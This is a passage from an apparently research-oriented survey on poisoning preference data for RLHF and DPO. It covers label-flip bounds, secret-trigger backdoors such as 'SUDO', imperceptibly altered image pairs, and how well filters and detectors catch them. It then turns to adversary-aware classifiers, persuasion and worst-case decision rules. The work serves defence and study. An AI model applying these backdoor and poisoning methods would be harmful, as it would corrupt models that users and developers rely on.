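Training stops where the gradient is zero. An attacker who wants the weights to end up at some target θ† calculates g†, the gradient of the loss on the unpoisoned data at that target, then looks for the smallest set of label flips whose changes to the gradient add up to −g†. For example, if the attacker needs a total change of (0.3, 0.1) and three available flips contribute (0.2, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), flipping the first two labels is enough.

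This subset-selection problem is computationally hard in general, but a simple greedy search can work well. It flips the label whose vector is most closely aligned with the remaining gap, subtracts that vector from the gap, and repeats.

The feature lists have a length of at most 1, so no flip can shift the gradient by more than 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. In the example, ‖g†‖ = 0.316 and β = 0.1, which gives 0.316/0.2 = 1.58, so the attacker needs at least two flips. A developer can lower β to weaken each flip, but this also weakens the honest labels.

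A second result gives a condition under which no attack with K flips can succeed. Let B be the length of the longest flip vector, and let μ be the highest similarity between any two of them, from 0 for vectors at right angles to 1 for vectors along the same line. If ‖g†‖ is greater than ε, then no K flips can bring the gradient at the target to within ε of zero when

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)).

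If B = 1, a hundred flips can shift the gradient by at most 10 when all the vectors are at right angles, 46 when μ is 0.2, and 100 when μ is 1. Datasets in which the two options differ in the same way across many comparisons are therefore easier to attack.

The condition rules out only one target at a time. A defender rarely knows what the attacker wants, and an attacker who can't reach one harmful policy may be able to reach another that is nearly as harmful.

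Yang and colleagues tested their methods on comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They picked seven of 50 comparisons at random, calculated the target that flipping them would produce, and had two search algorithms recover the flips from the target. Both found exactly the right seven, and the greedy one took about a seventh of a millisecond. So if a good attack exists in this setting, it is easy to find. The test doesn't show that a few flips can produce a harmful model, because the researchers chose a target they knew the flips would reach, and seven flips were 14% of the data.

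An attacker can also achieve the same effect as an existing attack while flipping fewer labels. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that compute a weighted sum of fixed features. The labels affect the trained weights only through one total per feature. If there are far more comparisons than features, many sets of flips produce the same totals, and the attacker can choose the smallest set. With a single feature, for instance, flipping one comparison in which the answers differ by 1 has the same effect as flipping ten in which they differ by 0.1. The theory assumes the attacker can change the probability of each label by any amount, but real labels can only be flipped or left alone, so the actual reduction in flips may be smaller.

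### Does a larger dataset help?

Nika, Nöther and colleagues consider an attacker who adds comparisons instead of flipping labels (*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, 2025). They prove upper bounds on how many the attacker needs, which grow in proportion to the size of the honest dataset. In one case with a linear reward and target weights of length 1, the bound is about seven added comparisons for every honest one.

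The upper bound in this work gives an amount of data that is certain to be enough for an attack, so it doesn't show that an attacker needs more data as the dataset grows, although Yang and colleagues cite it as showing this. The lower bound that Nika and colleagues prove for DPO falls as the dataset grows, and it is uninformative for a large dataset. The same problem limits their finding that DPO resists distant targets better than training with a reward model does.

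The number of flips or additions an attacker needs should still grow with the dataset. The vector g† includes the pull of every honest comparison at the attacker's target. If the developer doubles the dataset with more comparisons of the same kind, that pull doubles, and so does the minimum number of flips needed to cancel it. An adversary therefore has to control some share of the data to change how a model answers ordinary prompts.

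The calculation changes when the attacker uses a secret trigger word, because honest comparisons don't contain the word and so don't affect what the model learns about a feature that appears only with it. In the simplified model, only the penalty for moving away from the reference model counteracts the poisoned comparisons, and that penalty doesn't grow with the dataset. A roughly fixed number of poisoned comparisons could therefore be enough for the attack to work, however much honest data the developer collects.

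### A secret word that unlocks harmful answers

Rando and Tramèr simulated a crowd worker who writes harmful prompts, adds the word "SUDO" to each one, and marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker hopes that anyone who later adds this word to a prompt will get an answer the model would normally refuse to give. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Without poisoning, the reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 75% of test pairs. Poisoning 0.5% of the training comparisons lowered this to 44% for prompts that contained the trigger, and poisoning 4% lowered it to about 30%, close to the 25% that a complete reversal would produce. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger hardly changed even when 10% of the data were poisoned, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack.

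The attacker gained little by poisoning the most harmful conversations instead of random ones. The choice of trigger also made little difference, and even a single dollar sign worked.

Getting the language model to behave this way was much harder and required poisoning about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. During reinforcement learning, the attacker no longer chooses or labels the answers. The language model has to produce harmful answers to prompts with the trigger before the reward model can reinforce them. Poisoning less than 5% was enough if training lasted longer or the attacker targeted only one topic, such as murder. The attack also assumed that the developer would reuse the poisoned prompts during reinforcement learning, which is common but avoidable.

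DPO has no separate reinforcement learning stage that might weaken an attack. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) applied the same attack to DPO and three related methods and questioned their robustness.

*RLHFPoison* (2023) flips labels to make a reward model favour longer answers. It avoids comparisons in which one answer is clearly better, because flipping those would noticeably raise the honest reward model's loss. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests attacks that insert a brand or politician into a model's answers, or that make the model less helpful or more toxic when a trigger appears. According to the summary in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025), small amounts of poisoned data had measurable effects in that benchmark, and models also responded to variations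 of the trigger that were not in the training data.

### Image models and honest labels

An attacker may not need to control the labels at all. In *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), Duan, Yao and colleagues show this for models that generate images from text. Their attacker submits pairs of images to honest annotators:

1. The attacker chooses a common phrase as the trigger, such as "fruit", and a hidden goal, such as strawberries.
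2. The attacker makes a good picture of other fruit and changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. The changes are hard to see, but they make the reward model's image encoder process the picture much as it would a picture of strawberries.
3. The attacker pairs this picture with a worse one that doesn't contain strawberries either.
4. Annotators choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to favour strawberries in response to prompts about fruit.

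The attacker has to know which public image encoder the developer uses. In a small blind study, a majority of three annotators chose the altered picture in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% of pairs as suspicious.

Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the training comparisons for two image models and trained each with DPO and with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often four of the six hidden goals appeared in pictures from one of the models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

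| Trigger | Hidden goal | Before | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Strawberries | 6% | 97% | 90% |
| CEO | Baldness | 9% | 92% | 65% |
| Traffic accident | Blood | 5% | 41% | 93% |
| Cat | Anime style | 0% | 16% | 2% |

Standard measures of image quality barely changed for ordinary prompts. The attack on cat pictures failed even though the poisoned reward models scored anime cats higher in about 90% of test pairs. A likely reason is that this image model almost never draws anime cats, so reinforcement learning had no such pictures to reward. The other image model sometimes did draw them, and it learned to draw them in 53% of pictures. Rando and Tramèr met a similar obstacle with language models, since a corrupted reward can only strengthen behaviour the model already shows during training.

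### How small a share is enough?

Published estimates of how much data an attacker needs to poison range from a thousandth of a percent to several percent, but they measure different things.

| Target of the attack | Share poisoned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, secret word (Rando and Tramèr) | 0.5% | Scores the safe answer higher in 44% of pairs, down from 75% |
| Finished language model, secret word (Rando and Tramèr) | About 5% | The word unlocks harmful answers |
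| Finished image model, common phrase (Duan and colleagues) | 2% | Hidden goal appears in 2% to 97% of pictures |
| Pretraining data (work reviewed by Abbas and colleagues) | 0.1% | Planted behaviour survives later safety training |
| Pretraining data, to make the model useless (same review) | 0.001% | Model fails when triggered |

The smallest poisoned shares come from pretraining, where the datasets are enormous. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, 0.001% is ten million tokens. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that the number of documents needed to plant one simple trigger during pretraining stayed nearly constant, at about 250, as models and datasets grew. This fits the argument that honest data do little to counteract a trigger they don't contain. It is less clear whether the same is true of preference data. Rando and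 Tramèr's 5% figure comes from one dataset, so the attack may need 5% of the comparisons in a dataset of any size, or it may need about 2,100 comparisons however large the dataset is.

For a related reason, a common phrase can work as a trigger. Prompts about fruit probably make up a small part of a general image dataset, so poisoning 2% of the dataset could corrupt much of what the reward model learns about fruit.

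Attacks without a trigger have to overcome all the relevant honest data, but choosing carefully which labels to flip can make this easier. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, split a reward model's internal activity into thousands of features and found 32 related to safety. They used these features to rank about 102,000 comparisons by how strongly each one reinforced safe behaviour, then flipped the labels of the highest-ranked comparisons. A small number of flips substantially lowered the reward model's score on a safety test but hardly affected its score on ordinary chat. The attacker in this experiment could see the whole dataset and reverse any label in it, which a single crowd worker can't do.

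### Can developers filter out the poison?

The method that Shi and colleagues used to choose labels for an attack can also help clean a dataset. When they removed the comparisons that the method ranked as doing least for safety, the reward model's safety score improved. But the ranking relies on a reward model already trained on safety data. If an attacker has poisoned those data too, the ranking may be wrong about the comparisons that matter most.

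Developers can also ask other people to relabel a random sample of the data. In the "SUDO" experiment with 0.5% of comparisons poisoned, a 5% sample would contain about 11 poisoned comparisons. If honest people disagree about a quarter of all pairs, those 11 would be hidden among more than 500 ordinary disagreements. Having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers would probably help more, because the attacker could no longer control both the trigger and the label.

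Neither check stops the attack on image models, because honest annotators prefer the altered pictures. Duan and colleagues tried six statistical detectors on their poisoned data. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the clean comparisons, each detector caught fewer than 7% of the poisoned ones, and at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5%, the best detector caught 24%.

Filtering the finished model's output worked only if the hidden goal was something the filter was built to block. One filter reduced the share of pictures with blood from 62% to 4%, but it rejected three-quarters of all pictures in that test. Filters barely reduced pictures of strawberries or bald executives, since neither is unsafe.

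There is less evidence about training methods that tolerate bad labels. Many of these methods assume that the bad labels are random mistakes rather than chosen to do damage. Duan and colleagues argue that such methods would weaken the false signal without changing its direction, so reinforcement learning could still amplify it, but they did not test this. Kusaka and colleagues report that in earlier experiments with label flips, existing defences gave only limited protection.

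### Annotators who exaggerate

Some annotators may simply want the model to reflect their own views. If a developer averages everyone's preferences, these annotators can gain influence by exaggerating theirs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two features. Ann cares only about the first feature and Ben only about the second. Option A provides 0.5 of each, while option B provides 0.75 of the first and none of the second.

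| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if Ann pretends to dislike the second feature | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Ann and Ben both label honestly, the developer chooses A. If Ann labels comparisons as though she disliked the second feature as much as she likes the first, the developer chooses B. She gains 0.25 and Ben loses 0.5.

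One dishonest annotator can do much more damage in a larger group. Suppose nine annotators mildly prefer one option, while a tenth annotator cares nothing about it and slightly prefers another. The second option also has a lot of some feature that nobody values. By claiming to care intensely about that feature, the tenth annotator can get the second option chosen and leave the other nine with nothing they value.

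A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof rule can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total value. The proof treats annotators as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof rule that can choose among three or more outcomes must always follow one particular voter. Any other strategyproof rule is limited to two fixed outcomes, and everyone may dislike both.

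Suppose the rule always follows the first of ten annotators, who values option A at 1 and option B at 0.99. The other nine value A at 0 and B at 1. The rule chooses A, which has a total value of 1 across the ten annotators, although B has a total value of 9.99. Choosing by lottery doesn't avoid the problem in the worst case.

Developers can do better if they leave annotators a small incentive to lie and make further assumptions. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median annotator's weight for each feature instead of the average. If three annotators give a feature weights of −1, 2 and 5, the average and the median are both 2. If the third annotator instead claims 50, the average rises to 17 but the median stays at 2. Their method also sets a margin of error around each annotator's estimated weights and chooses the policy with the best worst case within those margins.

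The most an annotator can gain by lying then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator labels. But the proof assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. Ann and Ben's options don't meet this condition, because getting more of the first feature means giving up the second.

The median can also fail to reflect a minority's strong preferences. If two-thirds of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and the rest give it 5, the average is 1 but the median is −1, however many annotators take part. The developer would then train the model to avoid a feature that is valuable on average, even though every annotator told the truth.

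## What changes when the agent models the adversary?

Most of the victims described so far treated their inputs and data as if nobody had chosen them. An agent that models the adversary also considers how likely the adversary was to make this offer, or send this message, under each of the agent's hypotheses. If its model of the adversary is right, updating using these likelihoods makes its estimates calibrated again.

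### The aware agent's update

Write pᵢ for the agent's probability for hypothesis i before an offer, and qᵢ for the probability that the adversary makes the offer if hypothesis i is true. After the offer, Bayes' rule gives

pᵢ′ = pᵢqᵢ / (p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ).

Only the ratios between the q's matter. Suppose the builder knows which measure of benefit is correct, and the health agency thinks the builder is four times as likely to propose the hospital wing if the correct measure is help for the worst off. The proposal then raises the agency's probability for that measure from 0.2 to 0.5. The wing's score falls from 6.1 to 2.3, the clinics' score rises from 5.9 to 6.3, and the agency pays for the clinics.

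The calibration proof applies unchanged to the new scores, because it covers selection by any rule that uses only the agent's data, and the data now include the offer.

The agency can also be wrong about the builder. If the ratio really is four to one, an agency that ignores it loses 4 points on average. If the builder would have proposed the wing in any case, an agency that wrongly suspects the builder chooses the clinics and loses only 0.2 points. That loss is small because the original decision was so close that even a ratio of 1.1 would have changed it.

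### Buying a company from someone who knows its value

Samuelson and Bazerman published a problem in 1985 that tests whether people make this update. A company is worth v to its owner, who knows v. The buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and that the company will be worth 1.5v under new management. The owner accepts any bid of at least v.

An unaware buyer reasons that the company is worth 75 to them on average, so a bid of 60 should earn 15. An aware buyer first works out what acceptance would reveal:

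1. The owner accepts 60 only if v is at most 60.
2. If the owner accepts, v is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60, and averages 30.
3. The company is then worth 45 to the buyer on average, so the buyer loses 15.

The owner accepts a bid of b with probability b/100, and the buyer then loses b/4 on average. The buyer's expected profit is therefore −b²/400, or −9 for a bid of 60, so the best bid is zero. Most people in the experiments Thaler describes bid between 50 and 75, as the unaware buyer does.

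The aware buyer's answer depends on the owner knowing v. An owner who knew only the average would accept 50 for a company worth 75 to the buyer, so a buyer who wrongly suspected inside knowledge would give up an average gain of 25.

Some buyers may understand that higher bids succeed more often but overlook what success implies about v. Such a buyer maximizes (b/100)(75 − b), bids 37.5, and expects to gain about 14, but loses about 3.5 on average. Economists call this buyer "cursed", after the winner's curse.

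A cursed buyer can also bid too little. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) analyses a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman that changed the range of possible values.

| Value to the owner | Best bid | Cursed bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Raising the bid attracts better companies, a benefit the cursed buyer overlooks. In the last row, this benefit is large enough to justify bidding the highest price any owner could want. Participants bid even more than the cursed buyer in the first case, where a general warning to be cautious would have helped them, and even less in the last, where it would have hurt them.

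People make the same mistake when there is no other person to misjudge. Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, replaced the owner with 100 face-down cards numbered 0 to 99. Participants bid, then turned over a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the card's value. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39 across versions of the experiment. Only 8% of bids were zero when participants had brief instructions and no practice, compared with 40% when they had detailed instructions and practice on a simpler version.

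In the simpler version, every card was worth either 0 or 99, so a bid of 99 had an equal chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. When Charness and Levin described the possible bids to other participants as lotteries like this one, about 80% chose correctly. People can evaluate the gamble but often don't see that their bid creates it. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) groups the takeover problem with the Monty Hall puzzle. In that puzzle, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and most people miss what his choice reveals.

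Practice in one setting may not carry over to another. Thaler reports that construction managers, who bid for contracts professionally, did no better than students in laboratory auctions. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb that work only in their own trade.

The correction also has to grow with the number of rivals. In one series of auctions, groups of three to five bidders made 65% of the profit that ideal bidders would have made. Groups of six or seven lost $0.88 per auction, while ideal bidders would have gained $4.68. Language models show a similar pattern. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), the winner of a sealed-bid auction lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven.

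### Simulating the attacker

The aware buyer knows exactly how the owner will respond to a bid, but the designer of a malware detector can't predict malware writers that precisely. Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, is a method for this situation. It models the problem from one decision-maker's point of view, treats the adversary's choice as an uncertain event, and estimates the probability of each choice by simulating an adversary whose goals and beliefs are also uncertain.

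Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks*, apply the method to a classifier that sees features x′, which an attacker may have altered from an original x. An unaware classifier uses p(y | x′), the probability of class y that it learned from clean data. The aware classifier averages over the possible originals instead:

Σₓ p(y | x) · p(x | x′).

It estimates p(x | x′) by simulation:

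1. Draw an original x from a model of clean data, and a class for it.
2. If the class is harmless, leave x unchanged. If it is malicious, draw a set of goals and beliefs for the attacker and find the alteration that serves them best.
3. Keep x if the result matches x′ closely enough, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat until there are enough originals, then average p(y | x) over them.

The last step loses some information because p(y | x) doesn't account for whether a file was altered. In this model attackers alter only malicious files, so an alteration is itself evidence of malice. Averaging the classes drawn in the first step would keep this evidence. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018), which presents an earlier version of the method, keeps it by applying Bayes' rule to the class directly.

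Gallego and colleagues tested whether their classifier could use 76 yes-or-no features to sort programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless software. An ordinary classifier was right 69% of the time on unaltered programs. Its accuracy fell to 53% when the attacker could alter one feature, 51% with two, 45% with three and 42% with four.

The tests of the defence covered only attacks on a single feature. The ordinary classifier scored 68% on clean files and 52% on attacked ones. The adversary-aware classifier scored 66% on attacked files, recovering 14 of the 16 percentage points lost.

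A simpler defence treated every file one change away from x′ as an equally likely original, and it scored 52%, no better than no defence. Averaging over possible originals helped only when the classifier also modelled which alterations an attacker would choose.

The test conditions favoured the defender. The defender's distributions for the attacker's goals and beliefs were centred on the true values, which a real defender would have to guess. The attacker also estimated its chance of success by averaging the ordinary classifier's predictions over 40 files similar to the altered one, so it was targeting a different classifier from the one being tested. An attacker who studied the aware classifier might do better.

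The amount of computation required also limits the method. A file with 76 features has 76 neighbours that differ in one feature, but about 1.36 million that differ in up to four. *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2019) keeps the calculation manageable by using only a random sample of possible originals and attacks.

For images, Gallego and colleagues moved the simulation into training. The network trains on simulated attacks of random strength and length, then classifies each new image directly. This made a small network substantially more robust to two standard attacks on handwritten digits. But the network no longer infers where a particular image might have come from, so the method is now a form of adversarial training.

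### Beliefs about beliefs

To predict an attack, the aware classifier has to estimate what the attacker expects it to do. Those expectations depend on the attacker's model of the classifier, which includes the classifier's beliefs about the attacker, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues suggest going up this hierarchy until the classifier has no more information, then using a vague distribution for the rest. As a shortcut, they also suggest assuming that the attacker's estimate of the chance of detection is close to the classifier's own.

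Where the classifier stops can matter a great deal, as a simple spam filter shows. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and the word "meeting" appears in 60% of legitimate messages and 10% of spam. A filter trained on these messages blocks any that lack the word and is right 75% of the time. But spammers can freely add the word. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding one such word to each spam message lowered a real filter's accuracy from 89% to 76% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%.

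Suppose the filter is built on the assumption that spammers add "meeting" to 70% of the messages that lack it. Under this assumption, the word appears in 73% of spam, and the probability that a message with the word is spam rises from 14% to 55%. The filter should now block messages with the word and let through those without it. The table shows how often the filter is right if the spammers add the word to every message or to none.

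| Filter blocks messages | Spammers | Filter is right |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word | Add nothing | 75% |
| Without the word | Add the word | 30% |
| With the word | Add the word | 70% |
| With the word | Add nothing | 25% |

In the first row, the spammers do better by adding the word, which leads to the second row. The filter then does better by switching, after which the spammers do better by leaving the word out. After the last row, the filter switches back and the cycle starts again. Predicting one more step ahead only moves the filter to another row. If its model of the spammers is one step out of date, it does worse than a coin toss.

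Level-k models handle the regress by fixing the number of reasoning steps. An agent at level 0 doesn't reason about others, and an agent at each higher level responds to an opponent one level below it. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, applies this scheme to agents that learn by trial and error against an opponent, and reports that they do better than agents that ignore the opponent. In the spam example, a level-k filter would do well against spammers at the level it assumes but badly against those one level higher.

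### Classification as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) were the first to treat spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. A full solution was too complex, so they worked out the best attack on an ordinary classifier, then the best classifier against that attack. This moves the filter from the first row of the table above to the third. Their classifier greatly outperformed an ordinary one at detecting spam.

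The method assumes that each side knows all of the other's parameters, an assumption that Lowd and Meek call unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. Naveiro and colleagues show that the method is a special case of theirs, in which the classifier knows the attacker's goals and beliefs exactly and so assigns probability 1 to one attack and 0 to all others.

Another approach is to look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the spam example, the spammers add "meeting" to five-ninths of their messages that lack it, so the word appears in 60% of both spam and legitimate mail. The filter blocks messages with and without the word at the same rate. It is right only 50% of the time because the word no longer helps distinguish spam from legitimate mail, but the spammers cannot lower its accuracy further.

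Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings Under Uncertainty*, model a defender who doesn't know which of several types of attacker it faces. The types have different payoffs, and the defender has a probability for each. In the basic model, both sides know everything else about the game. The defender's best strategy is to set a limit Gᵢ on what type i can expect to gain, then flag each input just often enough to enforce all the limits.

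Their main example is card fraud with one type of attacker, who gains the amount A of a payment if the bank lets it through and nothing if the bank flags it. The bank then flags a payment with probability

max(0, 1 − G/A).

A fraudulent payment of amount A above G gets through with probability G/A, so its expected value to the fraudster is A × G/A = G, however large A is. Lowering G reduces losses to fraud but blocks more honest payments. If the bank loses a share ℓ of the amount of each honest payment it blocks, and a fraction p of all payments are fraudulent, the total cost is lowest when a fraction p/((1 − p)ℓ) of honest payments exceed G.

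Roussillon and Loiseau took honest amounts from a record of 284,807 European card payments, 0.172% of them fraudulent, and replaced the recorded frauds with ideal fraudsters who respond to the bank's rule. If ℓ is 0.6%, the formula sets G so that 29% of honest payments exceed it, and the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time. If ℓ is 7.4%, only 2.3% exceed G, and the bank flags the same payment about 10% of the time.

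This rule avoids the regress because it doesn't depend on predicting which payment the fraudster will choose. Even a fraudster who knows the rule can't expect to gain more than G from a payment. But the limit applies to each payment separately. At a 90% flagging rate for €700, G is about €70, so a fraudster could make ten payments of €70 and the bank would flag none of them. Rios Insua and colleagues describe this response, with fraudsters learning to replace one large transaction with several small ones. The defender doesn't have to guess the attacker's beliefs, but it still has to list the attacker's options and payoffs correctly.

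### Steering a receiver who understands the sender

An adversary can influence even an agent that models the adversary perfectly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He designs the investigation, for example by choosing the forensic tests and witnesses, but he must report the result honestly, and the judge knows the design.

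With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best design incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Incriminating results then occur in

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

of all cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them. She convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

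The judge reasons correctly. Her probability of guilt is 0.5 after an incriminating result and 0 after any other, and both figures are calibrated. She reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, exactly as often as if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everybody. Her awareness therefore protects her from a loss, but the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence. If an unaware judge took every incriminating result as proof, the prosecutor could use a test that incriminates everybody, and she would be right only 30% of the time.

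A sender can steer an aware receiver only so far. If the receiver starts with probability p and acts only when that probability reaches t, honest evidence can get it to act at most p/t of the time. For example, a judge who starts with a 30% probability of guilt and requires 90% to convict would convict at most a third of defendants.

The prosecutor gains because the judge acquits by default, so weak evidence of innocence doesn't change the verdict. Many decisions have this structure. Suppose the health agency gives the third hypothesis, help for the worst off, a probability of 0.3 and keeps the relative probabilities of the other two the same. It then prefers the clinics and would switch to the wing only if that probability fell to 0.214. The builder pays for a study that always favours the wing if one of the other two hypotheses is true, and favours it 64% of the time if the third is true.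 Even though the agency fully understands the design, it builds the wing 89% of the time, compared with 70% after a study that always revealed the truth.

This kind of steering requires detailed knowledge of the receiver. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows that the judge convicts 40% of defendants, but not what share are guilty. That share could be anywhere from 20%, if the evidence barely justifies each conviction and every acquitted defendant is certainly innocent, to 70%, if every convicted defendant is certainly guilty and the rest are borderline cases. If he designs the investigation for a prior of 30% and the judge's prior is 25%, an incriminating result raises her estimate of the probability of guilt only to 44%, which is too low for her to convict anyone.

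## Can worst-case rules, randomization or secrecy replace a model of the adversary?

An agent that models its adversary has to guess what the adversary knows and wants, and a wrong guess can leave it worse off than making no guess. Some decision rules require only a limit on what the adversary can do, and they guarantee a minimum result against any action within that limit.

### Choosing by the worst case

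Maximin scores each option by its lowest value under any hypothesis, then picks the option with the highest score. The health agency's clinics score 5 and the hospital wing scores −4, so the agency pays for the clinics. The rule ignores the posterior, so nobody gains by planting data to shift the probabilities. But the agency would also turn down a project worth 100 on two measures and 4.9 on the third, because its score would be 4.9, below the clinics' 5.

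In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler described a less extreme rule. The agent keeps a set C of probability distributions and chooses x to maximize

min over P in C of E_P[U(x)],

which is the lowest expected utility that any distribution in C gives it. If C contains one distribution, this is ordinary expected utility. If it contains all of them, it is plain maximin.

A set of this kind can replace an exact model of the builder. Suppose the agency knows only that the builder is between one and four times as likely to propose the wing if the correct measure is help for the worst off as if it is not. After the proposal, the probability of that measure is between 0.2 and 0.5. The wing's expected value is then between 2.3 and 6.1, and the clinics' is between 5.9 and 6.3. The agency compares the lowest value for each option and chooses the clinics. If the builder had no strategy, this choice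 gives up 0.2 points of expected value.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent follows this rule for some set C exactly when its preferences meet certain conditions. Most are standard, such as transitivity, but uncertainty aversion is not. It requires that an agent indifferent between two options like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio, and a correct bet on the colour of one ball pays $100. If C allows every ratio, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected payoff of $0. Choosing between the two bets by a fair coin toss has an expected payoff of $50 whatever the urn contains. The theorem doesn't specify which distributions belong in C, and the protection depends entirely on that choice.

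A manufacturer can still sell the agency the harmful screening programme that scores 7 on all three measures, because its worst case is also 7. Plain maximin also gives a rival a new way to rule out the clinics, by getting the agency to take seriously a hypothesis, however improbable, under which they are worth −10. An agency that averages and gives that hypothesis a probability of 1% would lower the clinics' score by only about 0.16.

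Adversarial training applies a worst-case rule to a network's weights w:

minimize over w the average of max loss(x + δ, y; w),

where the maximum covers every change δ that the attacker may make to input x, and y is the correct answer. If the developer could find the true maximum, no allowed attack could raise the average loss on the training examples above the final value. For a linear model, the maximum is easy to find, because the most an attacker can move the score is proportional to the total size of the weights. Training therefore reduces the weights, including those on weak features that help with ordinary inputs. For a large network nobody can compute the maximum, and developers train against the strongest attacks they can find.

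A more cautious approach is to act only when the hypotheses agree. Demski describes such a rule in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 hypotheses are corrupt, and it makes a prediction only if all 100 give nearly the same probability. The agent then accepts a corrupt prediction only if it is close to the good hypothesis's. But the corrupt hypotheses can choose when to disagree and so stop the agent from predicting. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a similar method for combining generative models, with guarantees that hold if an adversary controls fewer than half of them. This method also sometimes abstains, and it needs good models to start with.

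### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose hypotheses cannot describe the whole world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses when it has grounds to, but assumes the worst distribution within each set.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them, but people's behaviour is much harder to predict and may depend on how the robot treated them before. The robot can therefore use a set of probability distributions for people's behaviour. Another example is an AI system that manages investments while other traders learn from its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

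In their framework, an environment may choose a different distribution from the set in every round, and may base its choice on everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret after T rounds is

T × (best guaranteed reward per round) − (expected total reward).

Appel and Kosoy prove upper bounds on this regret. In two special cases the bound grows roughly in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero. Realizability is a weaker assumption here because the agent needs only one hypothesis whose set contains the environment's behaviour. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis also learns to take advantage of a harmless environment if one of its hypotheses describes that environment narrowly enough.

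The guarantee is modest because it is relative to the best guaranteed reward, not the best choice in hindsight. It can fail against an adversary whose behaviour lies outside every set. The algorithm that achieves the bounds is also computationally inefficient.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this type, built for very small problems. In one test, the agent chose repeatedly between two arms of a slot machine. The first arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities could change every round. The agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It would have done so even if the first arm had paid better for a long time, because an adversary could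 be using that arm as bait. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

Another test shows both the benefit and the drawback of this caution. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agents didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents had a prior for whether the world was risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent had no such prior and assumed the worse case. The table shows the median regret, measured against the best policy for someone who knows the true world.

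| Worlds | Infra-Bayesian | Bayesian, correct prior | Bayesian, wrong prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | 9.6 | 9.6 | 609.6 |
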